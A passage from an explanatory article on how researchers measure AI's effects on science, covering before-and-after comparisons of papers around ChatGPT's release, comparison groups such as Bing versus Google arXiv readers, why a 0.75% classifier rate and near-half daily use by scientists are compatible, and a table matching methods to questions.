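
Another approach is to compare all papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with all papers from afterwards. Researchers do not have to decide which papers used AI, so there are no labelling errors, and the comparison includes the effects of AI use that papers do not mention. However, anything else that changed at about the same time could also explain a difference between the two groups.

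Bao and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison using 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They also ran the *Nature* classifier on the papers to show how AI research had grown, but the comparison does not depend on the classifier's labels.

Bao and colleagues first looked for null statements, such as "the drug had no effect on survival". The share of abstracts with no null statements had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged scientists to publish negative results. After ChatGPT's release, it rose sharply in both fields, especially medicine. Bao and colleagues suspected that chatbots might be removing null statements while polishing the text. To test this, they had a language model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change. This makes polishing alone an unlikely explanation, but it does not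 show that AI caused the rise.

They also measured each field's range of topics as the average distance of its papers from the field's center. In medicine, the range briefly grew after 2022 and then shrank. This is useful evidence on the contraction reported in the *Nature* study because it avoids two of that study's problems. A single stray paper affects an average less than it affects the largest distance, and the papers weren't selected for similar wording.

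Chatbots could also affect the result by making abstracts sound more alike, which would move papers closer together on the map even if their subjects were as varied as before. The team could have checked this by measuring how far the 100,000 polished abstracts moved. Gaps in OpenAlex's abstracts could affect the result too. Bao and colleagues call the analysis descriptive and say that causal claims would require evidence of who actually used a language model.

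*Return of the solo author* (2026) applies the same approach to papers with a single author. Their share had long been declining, but the decline slowed or reversed after ChatGPT's release. One explanation is that a chatbot can do some of the work that once required a coauthor. But most peer-reviewed papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed, so a change that begins immediately may have another cause. The explanation better fits a change that grows over the following years.

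A comparison group can rule out some other causes. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared people who reached arXiv through Bing with people who reached it through Google, before and after that date. Relative to Google users, Bing users began to open books 26.3% more often and to read slightly newer papers. A general change in science should have affected both groups, so the chatbot is a more convincing explanation. However, this result concerns what people read in the first months of one product.

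Without a comparison group, a before-and-after study can also miss real effects. If AI narrows the topics of one paper in five by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged, the average breadth falls by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from other changes.

### Why 0.75% and nearly half can both be right

The *Nature* classifier flagged 0.75% of papers, while nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey use AI every day. These figures are compatible for three reasons.

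First, the 0.75% is an average over papers from 1980 to March 2025, whereas Google published its survey in September 2026. Even if every paper from 2023 onward had used AI and no earlier paper had, the overall share would be only 11.6%.

The classifier and the Google survey also measure different uses of AI. The classifier looks for papers whose titles and abstracts present AI as a method or topic. Google asked about any form of AI, including chatbots that summarize articles or correct paragraphs. Suppose 100 scientists each publish one paper this year, 47 of them use a chatbot every day, and only two of the papers name an AI method in the abstract. The classifier will flag about 2% of the papers, while the survey will report 47% daily use.

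Finally, one figure counts papers and the other counts people. A scientist who uses AI every day may publish one paper a year or none.

Both figures could be inaccurate, but correcting them would not make them equal. If chatbots had helped with half of the papers from 2023 onward, that would be about 2.4 million, nearly eight times as many as the classifier flagged in the whole collection.

Many of the researchers in the *Nature* study's group without AI have probably used chatbots in recent years. If half of that group used chatbots and published 36% more as a result, the group's average output would rise by 18%. The gap between the two groups would then look smaller, unless researchers in the AI group gained just as much from chatbots.

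### Which method suits which question

The methods are most useful when researchers match them to the question they want to answer.

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How has research that names AI as a method or topic grown since 1980? | Classifier for titles and abstracts | Misses AI use that the abstract leaves out |
| How many papers mention a particular tool, such as AlphaFold? | Term list | Misses papers that describe the tool without naming it |
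| How many studies use AI anywhere in their methods? | Language model reading a random sample of full texts | Limited access to articles, and authors may not report AI use |
| How many recent papers contain chatbot writing? | Excess vocabulary | Gives a minimum and cannot judge single papers |
| How many scientists use AI, and how often? | Survey of a random sample of scientists | Depends on who answers and how the question defines use |
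| What do scientists use chatbots for? | Company usage records | Covers one company's users, with little outside checking |
| Does adopting AI change a scientist's output? | Usage records linked to publications, with a comparison group | Requires consent and company data, and adopters may differ from others |
| Has science as a whole changed since ChatGPT? | Comparison of all papers before and after its release | Cannot easily separate AI from other causes |
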